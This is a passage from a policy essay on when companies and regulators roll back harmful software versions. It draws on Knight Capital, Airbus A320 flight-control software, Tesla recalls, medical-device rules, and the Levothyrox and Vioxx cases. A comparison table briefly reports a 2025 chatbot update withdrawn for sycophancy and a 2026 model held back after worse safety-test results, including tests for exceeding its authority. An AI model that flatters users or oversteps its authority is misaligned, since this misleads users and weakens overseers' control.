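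Knight used a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted how many shares Knight had bought or sold, and they never checked whether Power Peg still worked without it.

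A technician then forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

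As the unwanted trades accumulated, Knight's engineers looked for the cause on the live system. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old Power Peg function, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the fault spread from one server to the other seven.

The old code had seemed safe because for years no order had used the flag. By August 1 orders were using it, so restoring the code did not restore the system's July behavior. The video app would run the same risk if version 13 had to process the "friends only" accounts that a later release had created. Knight needed to stop sending orders first and find the cause afterward, but it had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no supervisory procedures to guide staff in an emergency.

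Knight had also missed a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In a later settlement, the SEC (2013) required the company to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Knight's failure is an imperfect guide to social media because Knight's losses grew by the minute, so its engineers had no time to test the old code on a spare machine. A company reversing a slow harm has time to test the rollback first, and Knight's experience is a good reason to do so.

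### What prompted each decision

| Case | Signal | Time to act | Version users ended up on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | Four days to start, about one more to finish | The previous version, which had no launch test for sycophancy | Less sycophancy, according to OpenAI, but no published data on users' well-being |
| Return of GPT-4o, 2025 | Complaints and canceled subscriptions | A promise within a day, and a menu option within a week | GPT-4o for paying users who chose it, GPT-5 for others | GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months |
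| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests | Before release | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had tested for exceeding its authority | A new model 50 days later |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A flood of unwanted trades | Less than 45 minutes | Old code on seven servers, with new orders coming in | The fault spread |

None of these decisions followed a preregistered population test, in which the company writes down the harm measure and the margin in advance and then compares randomly chosen groups of users. Neither did two reversals involving regulators, TikTok's withdrawal of the TikTok Lite rewards program in the European Union and Airbus's return to older flight-control software on A320 jets. Spotify's routine reversals come closer, but they concern single features, and its guardrail measures need not relate to health.

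The cases are also a skewed sample, because companies reverse a release when something obvious goes wrong, and the public hears about it when many people are upset. If the April 2025 update had flattered people only slightly, they might have enjoyed it, the A/B test would still have looked good, and OpenAI would have had no reason to reverse it. Companies don't reverse a release over a slow harm that nobody measures. They therefore haven't tried this kind of rollback, and the lack of examples is little evidence about whether it would work.

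A quarterly population test would not have replaced the signals that OpenAI used in April. The bad version was in use for less than a week, and a survey at the end of June would have come two months after OpenAI withdrew it. Even a survey on the day the rollback finished would have covered the past two weeks, and users had the update for at most five of those days. A company that relied only on quarterly surveys could have left the update running until the summer. Complaints alone, however, would miss any harm that people don't notice or don't blame on the product.

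## How do rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices handle software reversal?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices can make a company replace faulty software. The replacement is often a new release but can also be an older version, which usually needs no new approval if its original approval hasn't been withdrawn.

| Sector | What makes a version lawful | How people identify it | Who can order a change | Does going back need new approval? |
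|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | An aviation authority approves the design and major changes to it | Part number | The aviation authority | No, unless an order bars the older version |
| Cars under UN rules | A national authority approves each type of vehicle | A software number for each UN regulation | National authorities and, in the EU, the European Commission | Usually not, if the existing approval still covers the older version |
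| Cars in the US | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards | The manufacturer's release number | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | No |
| Medical devices in the US | The FDA clears or approves most riskier devices | Device identifier and version number | The FDA | Usually not, if the device returns to what the FDA last cleared |

### The Airbus A320 reversal

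On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to US investigators (NTSB Reports, 2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. French investigators write in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control passed from one of the plane's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) to the other. These computers move the surfaces that tilt the plane up, down and sideways.

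Airbus tried to reproduce the event on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. SIDC's *Single Event Upset* reports that this ruled out every explanation except radiation, which can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus found that one recent software version, L104, was vulnerable when it ran on the ELAC B model of the computer. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators hard enough to overload the plane's structure.

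On November 28, 29 days after the incident, Airbus sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), which called for "reversion" to the previous version, L103+, before each plane's next flight. The alert alone was only a manufacturer's instruction, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it legally binding the same day by issuing an emergency airworthiness directive. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also issued its own emergency directive that day. Airlines could still fly an unmodified plane to a repair base, but only without passengers and for no more than three flights.

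If the plane and its computers could load new software, a mechanic read the part numbers of both computers, loaded L103+ into one, checked that its part number had changed, and then did the same with the other. Airbus allowed three hours of labor for this. If either the plane or its computers couldn't load software, the mechanic had to replace both computers with ones that already had L103+.

Airbus estimated that the problem might affect about 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 planes in the A320 family. Industry sources told The National (2025) that about two-thirds of the 6,000 would need only a short stop to load the older software, while hundreds might need new hardware and weeks out of service. ch-aviation (2025) understood that the planes needing new hardware were older models. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 planes were still waiting by December 1, so airlines had dealt with more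 than 98% of the 6,000 in three days.

In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that its directive covered 2,007 American planes, about 550 of which might need work. It put labor at $255 per plane, or $140,250 for all 550. That total leaves out parts, for which the FAA had no reliable figure, and the cost of canceled flights. The FAA normally has to ask for public comments before it makes a rule, but it skipped this step because of the danger and invited comments afterward, until February 19, 2026.

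### Why airlines went back to L103+ and no further

Airbus wrote that none of the earlier ELAC B versions had the radiation problem, but EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) had already barred L103 and four older versions from the newer A320neo family. Simulations had shown that if two or three of a plane's speed probes gave the same wrong reading, its flight path could become unstable after takeoff. This had never happened in service, but EASA required airlines to install L103+ or a later approved version within nine months.

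For these planes, L103+ was therefore the only version that avoided both known faults. A rollback rule for feeds also needs to avoid bringing back an old fault. Aviation handles this well because EASA publishes a list of barred part numbers that any mechanic can check. A platform would need a similar list of versions that had failed on any harm measure.

Some planes probably also lost useful features in the reversal. Airbus had introduced L104 to support the first step of a voluntary upgrade program, described in its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), that is meant to prevent pilots from losing control. One of the program's features, explained in Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, limits how far the nose can rise after the plane has lost its normal protections. Airbus and the regulators accepted the loss of whatever L104 had added because airlines had flown safely without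 L104 for years and the new fault could break up a plane.

The approved flight manual also had to match the restored software. This is easy to overlook with consumer products. For example, a help page might still tell parents about a safety setting that the restored version doesn't have.

### One incident and a laboratory finding

There was almost no statistical evidence against L104. About 53% of the A320 family had the affected configuration, so if those planes flew as much as the others, a random fault unrelated to L104 would still have had a slightly better than even chance of occurring on a plane with L104. The evidence would have fallen far short of a trigger like the video app's.

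The case rested on the laboratory work, which left much unexplained. Airbus (2025) blamed intense solar radiation, but solar physicists at SIDC note that no solar particle storm was under way on October 30 and consider a cosmic ray from deep space more likely. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software safety engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) explains why an update could create a weakness to radiation. Programmers can protect against radiation by storing three copies of important data, so that the computer can detect and repair a damaged one, or by having several computers repeat a calculation and using the majority result. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions without enough of this protection but calls this a guess. The US investigation was still open in May 2026.

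Airlines could go back to L103+ without an answer, because they only needed to know that it lacked the fault. Lubin and Gilbert's full-product rollback has the same advantage. But Airbus had evidence about a mechanism and hardly any about outcomes. A platform that failed a population test would have good evidence about outcomes, but perhaps none about what caused them.

The 29-day investigation carried a risk because airlines were still flying with L104. On November 11, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, according to SIDC. No similar incident seems to have followed, but a longer investigation would have left more flights exposed.

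### Moving forward again

EASA's emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), named L103+ as the only acceptable version. Taken literally, this would have kept the affected planes on that version even after Airbus had written a better one. In July 2026, EASA replaced it with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still bans L104 but lets airlines install any later version that Airbus's instructions allow. EASA had published a draft in April and taken comments for two weeks.

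Just over seven months passed between the order to return to the old software and a general rule for moving to a newer version. That delay may be acceptable for a flight computer, which rarely needs new features. The video app is updated weekly, so the same delay would hold up about 30 releases. A regulator that orders an app rolled back should probably include the conditions for leaving the old version in the original order.

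### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires of cars

Most countries outside North America that regulate car software do so through rules agreed at the United Nations. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software updates. It took effect in January 2021 and became compulsory for all new cars in the EU in July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for the way it manages updates, then approval for each type of vehicle.

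The approval depends on being able to tell which software a car has. A modern car contains software for braking, steering and many other systems, each with its own UN regulation, so one number for the whole car would change constantly. The manufacturer instead gives each regulated system a software identification number, or RXSWIN. In an example from UL Solutions, a testing company, the first part of the steering system's number refers to UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering, and the second identifies the manufacturer's software version. An inspector can compare the number in the car with the number in the approval. If a software change requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer has to change the number.

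An update to the music player would not change the steering number. A platform could similarly give its ranking model, notifications and age settings separate numbers so that an evaluator could see which parts had changed since the last test, though it would still need a number for the combination.

In 2026, officials were still discussing how to apply the numbering to cars already on the road. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would require a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs show that the same group was also debating which UN regulations should use the numbers. Specialists need more than five years to settle this for brakes and steering, so a regulator shouldn't expect to settle it quickly for feeds.

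### A failed installation is different from a harmful version

The rule on reversal in Regulation No. 156 covers only updates that fail or stop partway. The car must then be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the copy of the regulation hosted by Glama defines as a way of operating after a failure "without an unreasonable level of risk." Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, lists restoring the previous version among the requirements for updates sent over the internet, along with a check that the car has enough power to finish the update.

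Suppose a car's battery runs low while it is installing new steering software, leaving the old version partly gone and the new one incomplete. The car would satisfy the rule either by switching back to a complete copy of the old version or by not starting until a mechanic repairs it.

If the installation succeeds but drivers with the new version have 5% more crashes over the next six months than drivers with the old one, the rule on failed updates does not apply, because the update did what the manufacturer intended. Other laws may still require the manufacturer to recall the cars, but Regulation No. 156 does not require it to restore the previous version or specify how to compare the two groups of drivers. Every release of the video app that led to the September failure would pass a similar rule, because each was installed correctly.

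The car rule is still worth copying because it makes manufacturers build in rollback before they need it. But a car only has to keep the previous version until the new one is safely installed, and slow harms take far longer than that to appear.

### Tesla's reversal in October 2021

The United States has no approval system for car software. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so Tesla did not need permission to go back to an older release in 2021, but it did have to report what had gone wrong.

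Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla sent version 2021.36.5.2 to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" software. The next morning, drivers began to report false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces these faults to two chips that could lose contact when a car woke from a low-power mode. The programs that interpreted the cameras' video then ran unevenly and misjudged how fast other vehicles were moving.

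Within hours, Tesla canceled the update for cars that hadn't installed it, and on affected cars it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored "the nearest available version," or did both. Elon Musk announced on Twitter that Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily," referring to the driver-assistance software's version number (NDTV, 2021). By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

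Tesla declared a recall of 11,728 cars on October 26. It knew of 39 customer reports that might be related to the defect, but no crashes or injuries. By November 12, every car had the repaired version or a later one. Tesla planned to mail letters to owners on December 28, more than six weeks after the last car was fixed.

The official remedy in the recall report is the new release, so legally the rollback was only a stopgap. It was sensible because it got people away from the fault while engineers looked for the cause. Disabling emergency braking was more questionable. It probably lasted only a day or two, but it removed a protection that might have prevented a real crash.

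Tesla may have filed so quickly because NHTSA was already scrutinizing its software updates. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn’t issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reported less than two weeks earlier that the agency had questioned a September update that helped Autopilot recognize parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA held that a company that fixes a safety defect must file a recall even if it sends the fix over the internet. This matters for platforms, which can change a product overnight without telling anyone, because a recall report publicly records the fault, the number of people exposed and the date of the repair.

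### When the software works as designed

A feature that works as intended can still be a defect. In October 2020, Tesla gave its test drivers a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs without stopping completely, as Tesla had intended. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the company met NHTSA twice in January 2022, 15 months after the function's release, and then agreed to disable it in new releases.

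A more recent case shows why a repair needs checking. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, with a new software release as the remedy, because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had already complained that violations continued in November after Waymo updated the software.

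Both cases resemble a harmful feed more than a loose wire does, because the company chose the behavior or trained the software that produced it. But a police officer can see a car roll through a stop sign, while showing that a ranking model raised depression by half a percentage point requires comparing two large groups of people.

### Medical devices in the United States

Medical regulators are more used to evidence of harm across a population than car and aircraft regulators are. The FDA must clear or approve most medium- and high-risk devices, including some that consist only of software, before companies can sell them. A company must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change probably needs no new application if it only returns the device to its most recently cleared specification.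 The guidance is mainly about fixing bugs, but restoring a cleared version should normally qualify.

US medical device rules distinguish a correction, such as a repair made where people use the device, from a removal, in which the company takes the device somewhere else. Loading older software onto a hospital's scanners would be a correction. If the company does this to reduce a risk to health, it must report it to the FDA within ten working days of starting. The report must include the number of devices and the names and addresses of those who received them. If the company decides it doesn't have to report a correction, it must keep a record of its reasons. The FDA can order a recall when a device could cause death or serious harm, but companies start nearly all recalls themselves.

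Returning to an earlier version isn't always practical. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could interrupt insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Tandem told users to install version 2.7.1. As with the video app, even returning to the earlier code would have required a new release.

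### Approving changes in advance

The usual approval process is awkward for AI medical devices because a company may want to retrain its software every few months. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the device. In guidance finalized in 2024, the agency asks companies to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

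For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a set of test scans and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. The company wouldn't need a new application to release a version that passes, but it would need one for a version that fails or for a change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumors.

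This is probably the best model for a feed. Since a regulator could not review every weekly release of the video app, it could approve the harm measure, the margin and the test once, then check that the company followed them. The plan could also specify which version the company must restore after a failure. The main difficulty is that testing a new version's effect on depression requires people to use it for months, whereas stroke software can be tested on stored scans in an afternoon.

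The law also guards against biocreep, the build-up of small losses. Companies often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under an approved plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized. This is like comparing every version of the video app with version 1.

### EU duties after sale

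The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting data about a device for as long as people use it. They must report each serious incident individually. Article 88 covers problems too minor to report one at a time, such as a rash under a glucose sensor. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these problems if it could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks. They must also decide in advance how they will detect such an increase and over what period.

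Suppose a rash affects two in every 1,000 users of a medical device one year and three in 1,000 the next. With enough users, that increase shows that something is wrong, even though no single case would. National authorities can then require the manufacturer to act.

Article 88 comes closer than any rule for aircraft or cars to being triggered by harm across a population, but it depends on people connecting a problem with the device. That connection is obvious when a sensor leaves a rash in its own shape, whereas someone who has slept badly and felt low for months may never think to blame an app.

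### What feeds and chatbots lack

No authority has approved a particular version of a typical feed or chatbot as safe for its users' mental health, so a regulator has no equivalent of L103+ to name. A company's own records can identify a version but can't show that it is safe.

The duty to report is also much weaker for digital products. Some newer AI laws require companies to report serious incidents, but a small rise in depression across millions of people doesn't produce an incident to report. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the GPT-4o update, whereas Tesla had to file a report even though nobody had been hurt.

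Finally, regulators of physical products can find out how many people still have a faulty version. Airlines had to report to Airbus within a week of completing the A320 work. NHTSA collects similar figures from carmakers. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V00D* (2025), on a Tesla recall over rearview cameras, lists 301,136 cars repaired out of 356,309, or about 85%, more than three years after the company began notifying owners. A platform usually has better information, because its own computers decide which version each person gets, but no authority has a right to see it.

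### What a rollback duty would have to add

Copying these rules would not be enough for a statistical harm, because they mostly apply only after people notice that something has gone wrong. Version 39 of the video app raised the rate of positive depression screens from 10.0% to 10.9%. Across ten million users, that is 90,000 people on top of the million who would have screened positive anyway. Even if all 1.09 million wrote to a regulator, nobody could tell which 90,000 the app had affected. The law would have to require the company to run the holdout and screen users for depression.

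It would also need a definition of a defect that doesn't depend on a broken part. US car law partly provides one. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without explaining the engineering cause. But each of those failures was a wheel that had visibly broken. For a feed, the law would have to define the defect as a difference between the two groups that exceeds the harm margin.

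EASA acted on the A320 after one incident because the next one might have killed everyone on a plane. That speed would be a poor model for a digital product. When a harm takes months to measure, the company has time to challenge the result, but a deadline is still necessary because people remain on the harmful version during the dispute.

The order should also require a new survey of users after the rollback, because checking the app's version number would confirm only that the company had restored version 13, not that people were better off. With the aircraft, a mechanic can confirm from a part number that a plane has L103+, and Airbus has laboratory evidence that this version resists the fault.

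## How far does the comparison with recalls of physical goods hold?

A recall is only one of the possible remedies for a kettle that gives people electric shocks. Each of these remedies has a rough equivalent for the video app.

| Remedy | For a kettle | For the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sale order | The manufacturer and shops stop supplying it | Stop giving version 39 to new users |
| Withdrawal | Shops and warehouses send back unsold kettles | Remove the app from app stores |
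| Recall | Customers return kettles they already own | Shut the app down for existing users |
| Repair | The company fixes the wiring | A forward fix or a feature reversal |
| Replacement | The customer gets a safe kettle of the same type | A rollback |
| Refund | The customer gets the money back | Return of any subscription fee |

A rollback is closest to a replacement. Recall and replacement overlap in practice, because the owner of a recalled kettle is normally offered a repair, a replacement or a refund.

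### What evidence each remedy requires

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a "substantial product hazard," which federal law defines as a defect or a violation of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. For a defect, both the severity of the risk and the number of products sold count, so a small risk across millions of products might qualify.

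The evidence required depends on the step. A company must report to the Commission as soon as it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create such a hazard. Before ordering a company to stop distribution, or to offer repairs, replacements or refunds, the Commission must normally offer a hearing and determine that the hazard exists. A federal court can order a recall of an "imminently hazardous" product, which according to govinfo means one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. A slow rise in depression would be hard to fit into that definition.

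Until 2008, a company ordered by the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission to remedy a product could choose between repair, replacement and refund. Congress then gave that choice to the Commission. When the Commission reviews a company's plan, it must consider whether the repair or replacement changes what the product was meant to do. A rollback law would also have to specify who chooses the remedy, because most companies would rather try a forward fix that keeps their newest features.

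*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, requires manufacturers that have reason to believe a product they sold is dangerous to immediately correct the problem, by withdrawal or recall if appropriate, and inform consumers and the authorities. A product is dangerous if it presents more than the minimal, acceptable risk that goes with its use. In a recall, the manufacturer must normally offer consumers a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

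Neither law requires a statistical test. One shock may be enough if an engineer can find the loose wire and show that other kettles have it too.

### What batch numbers can and can't do

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 kettles in a year, and the 20,000 from one week in May have a badly soldered wire. EU law requires products to carry a type, batch or serial number, and a recall notice has to show customers which numbers to look for. American notices normally give the model number, the number of units and the dates of manufacture. The company can therefore recall only the 20,000 faulty kettles.

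Batch numbers can't narrow a recall if the fault is in the design, because every kettle of that model has it. A harmful release is like a design fault. Everyone outside the holdout has version 39, so the version number shows when people were exposed but doesn't identify a group that the company could leave out of a rollback. The company could limit the rollback only if it could link the harm to something that some users don't have, such as a feature launched in only a few countries.

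### Does EU product law cover software?

The General Product Safety Regulation defines a product as "any item" and doesn't expressly include standalone software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret the definition to cover apps and chatbots. They also treat depression, anxiety and poor sleep as safety risks. On this reading, a feed that makes people depressed could be a dangerous product under existing law.

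The guidelines aren't binding, and some lawyers doubt that they should include standalone software. The law firm Cooley called its inclusion controversial (*European Commission*, 2024), and another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), considers it questionable given how lawmakers wrote the regulation. The regulation also excludes services, although it covers products that people use as part of a service. A feed could plausibly be a service or such a product. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

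Even if the regulation covers feeds, a failed population test might not be enough to show that a feed is dangerous. Under Article 6, a product is not considered dangerous just because a less risky one is available. This protects the maker of an ordinary kettle when a competitor sells a safer one. But the video app's September test compares the app with a less harmful product, version 1. A regulator would have to argue that the additional depression is an unacceptable risk in itself, which is easier if the law has already set a harm margin.

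The regulation has a similar gap for updates. According to its introductory recitals, a software update may need a new risk assessment if it substantially modifies a product and affects its safety. If 38 releases each raise the rate of positive depression screens by about 0.02 percentage points, the company could argue that none of them was a substantial modification, even though together they cause harm well above the margin.

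The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is clearer about software but deals only with compensation, so it gives courts no power to order a rollback. It counts software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. Under one of its recitals, software people use over the internet is a product but information is not. The app's ranking program would therefore be a product, but the videos it recommends probably wouldn't be.

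The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. It may still cover an older app, because a substantial change through an update or continuous learning counts as a new product launch, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. Companies also remain liable for defects in updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

This gives companies a reason to fix harmful versions, but another provision may discourage them from rolling back voluntarily. Courts must consider any recall or similar safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective. A company that voluntarily returned to version 13 might therefore give claimants evidence that version 39 was defective. A mandatory trigger would reduce this problem because the company would have to act anyway.

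### The return of the old Levothyrox

The closest physical parallel to a rollback involves a medicine, Levothyrox, although medicines have their own safety laws. Levothyrox replaces a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. About three million people in France take it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. In March 2017 its manufacturer, the German company Merck, began replacing the tablets with a new formula that kept the active ingredient but used mannitol and citric acid instead of lactose. The French drug regulator, ANSM, had asked for tablets that would keep their strength better in storage.

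Patients on the new formula began to report tiredness, dizziness, depression, muscle cramps and weight gain, according to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France. By the end of November, the authorities had received 17,310 reports of side effects, equivalent to about 0.75% of those patients.

In October, France's health minister ordered 130,000 boxes of the old formula, and half of them sold within two days, according to The Connexion. France was the first country to switch, so Merck still made the old tablets for other countries and could import them, under the name Euthyrox. On November 14, a court in Toulouse ordered Merck to supply the old formula "without delay" to 25 patients. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the penalty was €10,000 a day for each violation, and that the judge had visited a nearby pharmacy before ruling and found none of the old tablets. The ruling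 did not cover another 65 patients because they lived outside the court's area.

The old formula is still available, although doctors are not supposed to start new patients on it. ANSM now expects supplies to last until the end of 2028, more than 11 years after they resumed.

It is still unclear whether the new formula made people ill. Before the switch, Merck had tested both formulas on 204 healthy volunteers and found that, on average, they absorbed almost the same amount of the hormone from each. Concordet and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the results and found that for more than half of the volunteers, the difference between the formulas fell outside the range the trial allowed for the average. An average can hide large individual differences, but the reanalysis doesn't show that the new formula caused the differences in this trial, because each volunteer took each formula only once and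 absorption varies from day to day even with identical tablets.

A 2019 study by French health authorities compared about a million patients who switched in 2017 with a similar group from 2016. It found no increase in deaths or hospital stays but about 2% more visits to doctors. This is good evidence against a large rise in serious illness but much weaker evidence about tiredness or low mood. Publicity about the drug could explain the extra visits.

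The courts have not found that the new formula was defective. A court in Lyon rejected the claims of 4,113 patients in 2019. In 2020, an appeal court awarded about 3,300 of them €1,000 each because Merck had not told them clearly about the change, and France's highest court upheld the award in 2022. Investigators in a criminal case that began in 2018 have also examined what patients were told. Merck came under formal investigation in 2022 and said that this concerned how it had provided information about the change and not the new formula itself, as reported in *Drugmaker Merck placed under formal investigation in France over thyroid drug*. The regulator, ANSM, announced in *Levothyrox* (2022) that it was under investigation too. ANSM denies any offense. In May 2025 an appeal court refused to annul the decision to place it under investigation, and ANSM decided to take the case to the highest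 court.

A holdout could have answered much of the medical question. The video app's test needs 62,000 people in each group, or about 2.5% of the 2.5 million patients on the new formula. Pharmacies could have given randomly chosen, consenting patients the old tablets in identical boxes, so that patients wouldn't know which formula they were taking and blame the new one for ordinary headaches. France had no such comparison, so when it brought back the old version for patients who wanted it, it never found out how many of them needed it.

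### Vioxx and harm that no doctor could see

The case of the painkiller Vioxx had the evidence that the Levothyrox case lacked. A randomized trial showed that Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so its manufacturer withdrew it worldwide on September 30, 2004. The manufacturer was the American Merck & Co., which has been separate from the German Merck since the First World War.

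The trial was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 people who had already had such growths to take 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo every day for three years. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year, so the estimated risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

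Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx couldn't tell whether the drug had caused it. Researchers couldn't tell from the trial either, but they could estimate how many heart attacks the drug had added. Of every 1.50 events on Vioxx, 0.72, or 48%, would not have happened on the placebo. If the risk was the same for everyone, the chance that Vioxx had caused a particular patient's heart attack was just under half.

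For version 39 of the video app, the same calculation gives 0.9 out of 10.9, or about 8%. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would reject almost every individual claim against the app, even if the evidence that it harmed its users as a group was overwhelming. The Product Liability Directive allows courts to presume a cause when proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant still has to show that the cause is likely. Merck & Co. avoided this problem in 2007 when it agreed to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx for $4.85 billion. The settlement paid people who had had a heart attack or stroke soon after taking the drug, without making each of them prove that the drug caused it.

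Vioxx also supports Lubin and Gilbert's argument that society needs to be able to observe cause and effect before it has a full explanation. The company withdrew the drug while scientists were still debating how it damaged the heart. But the trial could be small because the drug nearly doubled the risk. The video app raises the rate of positive screens by only about 9% of its starting level, so detecting that effect requires a much larger trial.

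An earlier trial shows how the choice of comparison affects the remedy. In 2000, a study of about 8,000 people with arthritis found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck & Co. suggested that naproxen protected the heart, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. The explanation mattered a lot to a regulator deciding whether to ban Vioxx, but it hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs, because naproxen looked safer for the heart either way.

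Rolling back an app is like a patient's choice between two drugs, since the company only needs to know which of two versions is better for users. Deciding whether to ban the app would be more like a regulator's decision about whether a drug should be sold at all. Comparing versions on a single harm can mislead, however. In a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, arthritis patients on naproxen had fewer heart attacks but about twice as many serious stomach problems.

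### Where software differs

A software rollback reaches people more reliably than a recall of physical goods. The European Union says about a third of consumers keep using dangerous products even after seeing a recall notice, and it now bans reassuring words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" from these notices. The video app's owner can move nearly all ten million users to version 13 without asking them to do anything. If a rollback is cheap and easy to undo, a regulator can reasonably accept weaker evidence than it would need to recall ten million kettles.

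The same control makes a rollback easier to evade. A company can't put a discarded kettle back in someone's kitchen, but it could send out version 39's ranking model again a week after the rollback and call it version 40. American recall orders can also ban a company from selling the product. A rollback order needs a similar ban that covers the suspected features under any version number, or a test that new releases have to pass.

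The company doesn't have to manufacture version 13 again, either. It can copy the archived software as often as it likes, while French pharmacies initially had 130,000 boxes of the old Levothyrox for millions of patients. But the old tablets worked as they always had, whereas version 13 would need changes to handle six months of new data.

Individual choice also works better for medicines than for feeds. A patient who went back to the old Levothyrox got the same treatment regardless of what other patients took, but someone who returned to version 13 alone would still share the app with creators and friends on version 39. A regulator can let each patient decide, but may therefore have to decide for all users of a feed, including those who were happy with version 39.

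The comparison with a recall is weakest on what people are left with. Taking away a faulty kettle removes the risk of shock and leaves nothing to test. After a rollback, ten million people are using version 13, and someone has to show that it is safe. EU law requires a replacement product to be safe and of at least the same value and quality. Version 13 might not meet the quality requirement because it lacks the features from 26 later releases. The only evidence for its safety is that it was at most half a percentage point worse than version 1, and nobody had compared version 1 with having no app.

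If no earlier version is safe enough, the equivalent of a recall is to shut the app down. People who use it for free would have nothing to be refunded. After a shutdown, most users would probably move to other apps, just as patients who stopped taking Vioxx had to find other painkillers. One of those painkillers, Bextra, left the market in April 2005, partly because of its own risks to the heart.

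## Who could order a platform or AI company to roll back?

Courts and regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can force a platform to change its product, but the laws they would use don't mention returning to an earlier version. To order a rollback, a judge or official would have to argue that a broader power includes it. *New Mexico v. Meta* is the best guide to how someone might make that argument, because the judge explained which parts of a feed a court could change and which it should leave alone.

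### The nuisance ruling against Meta

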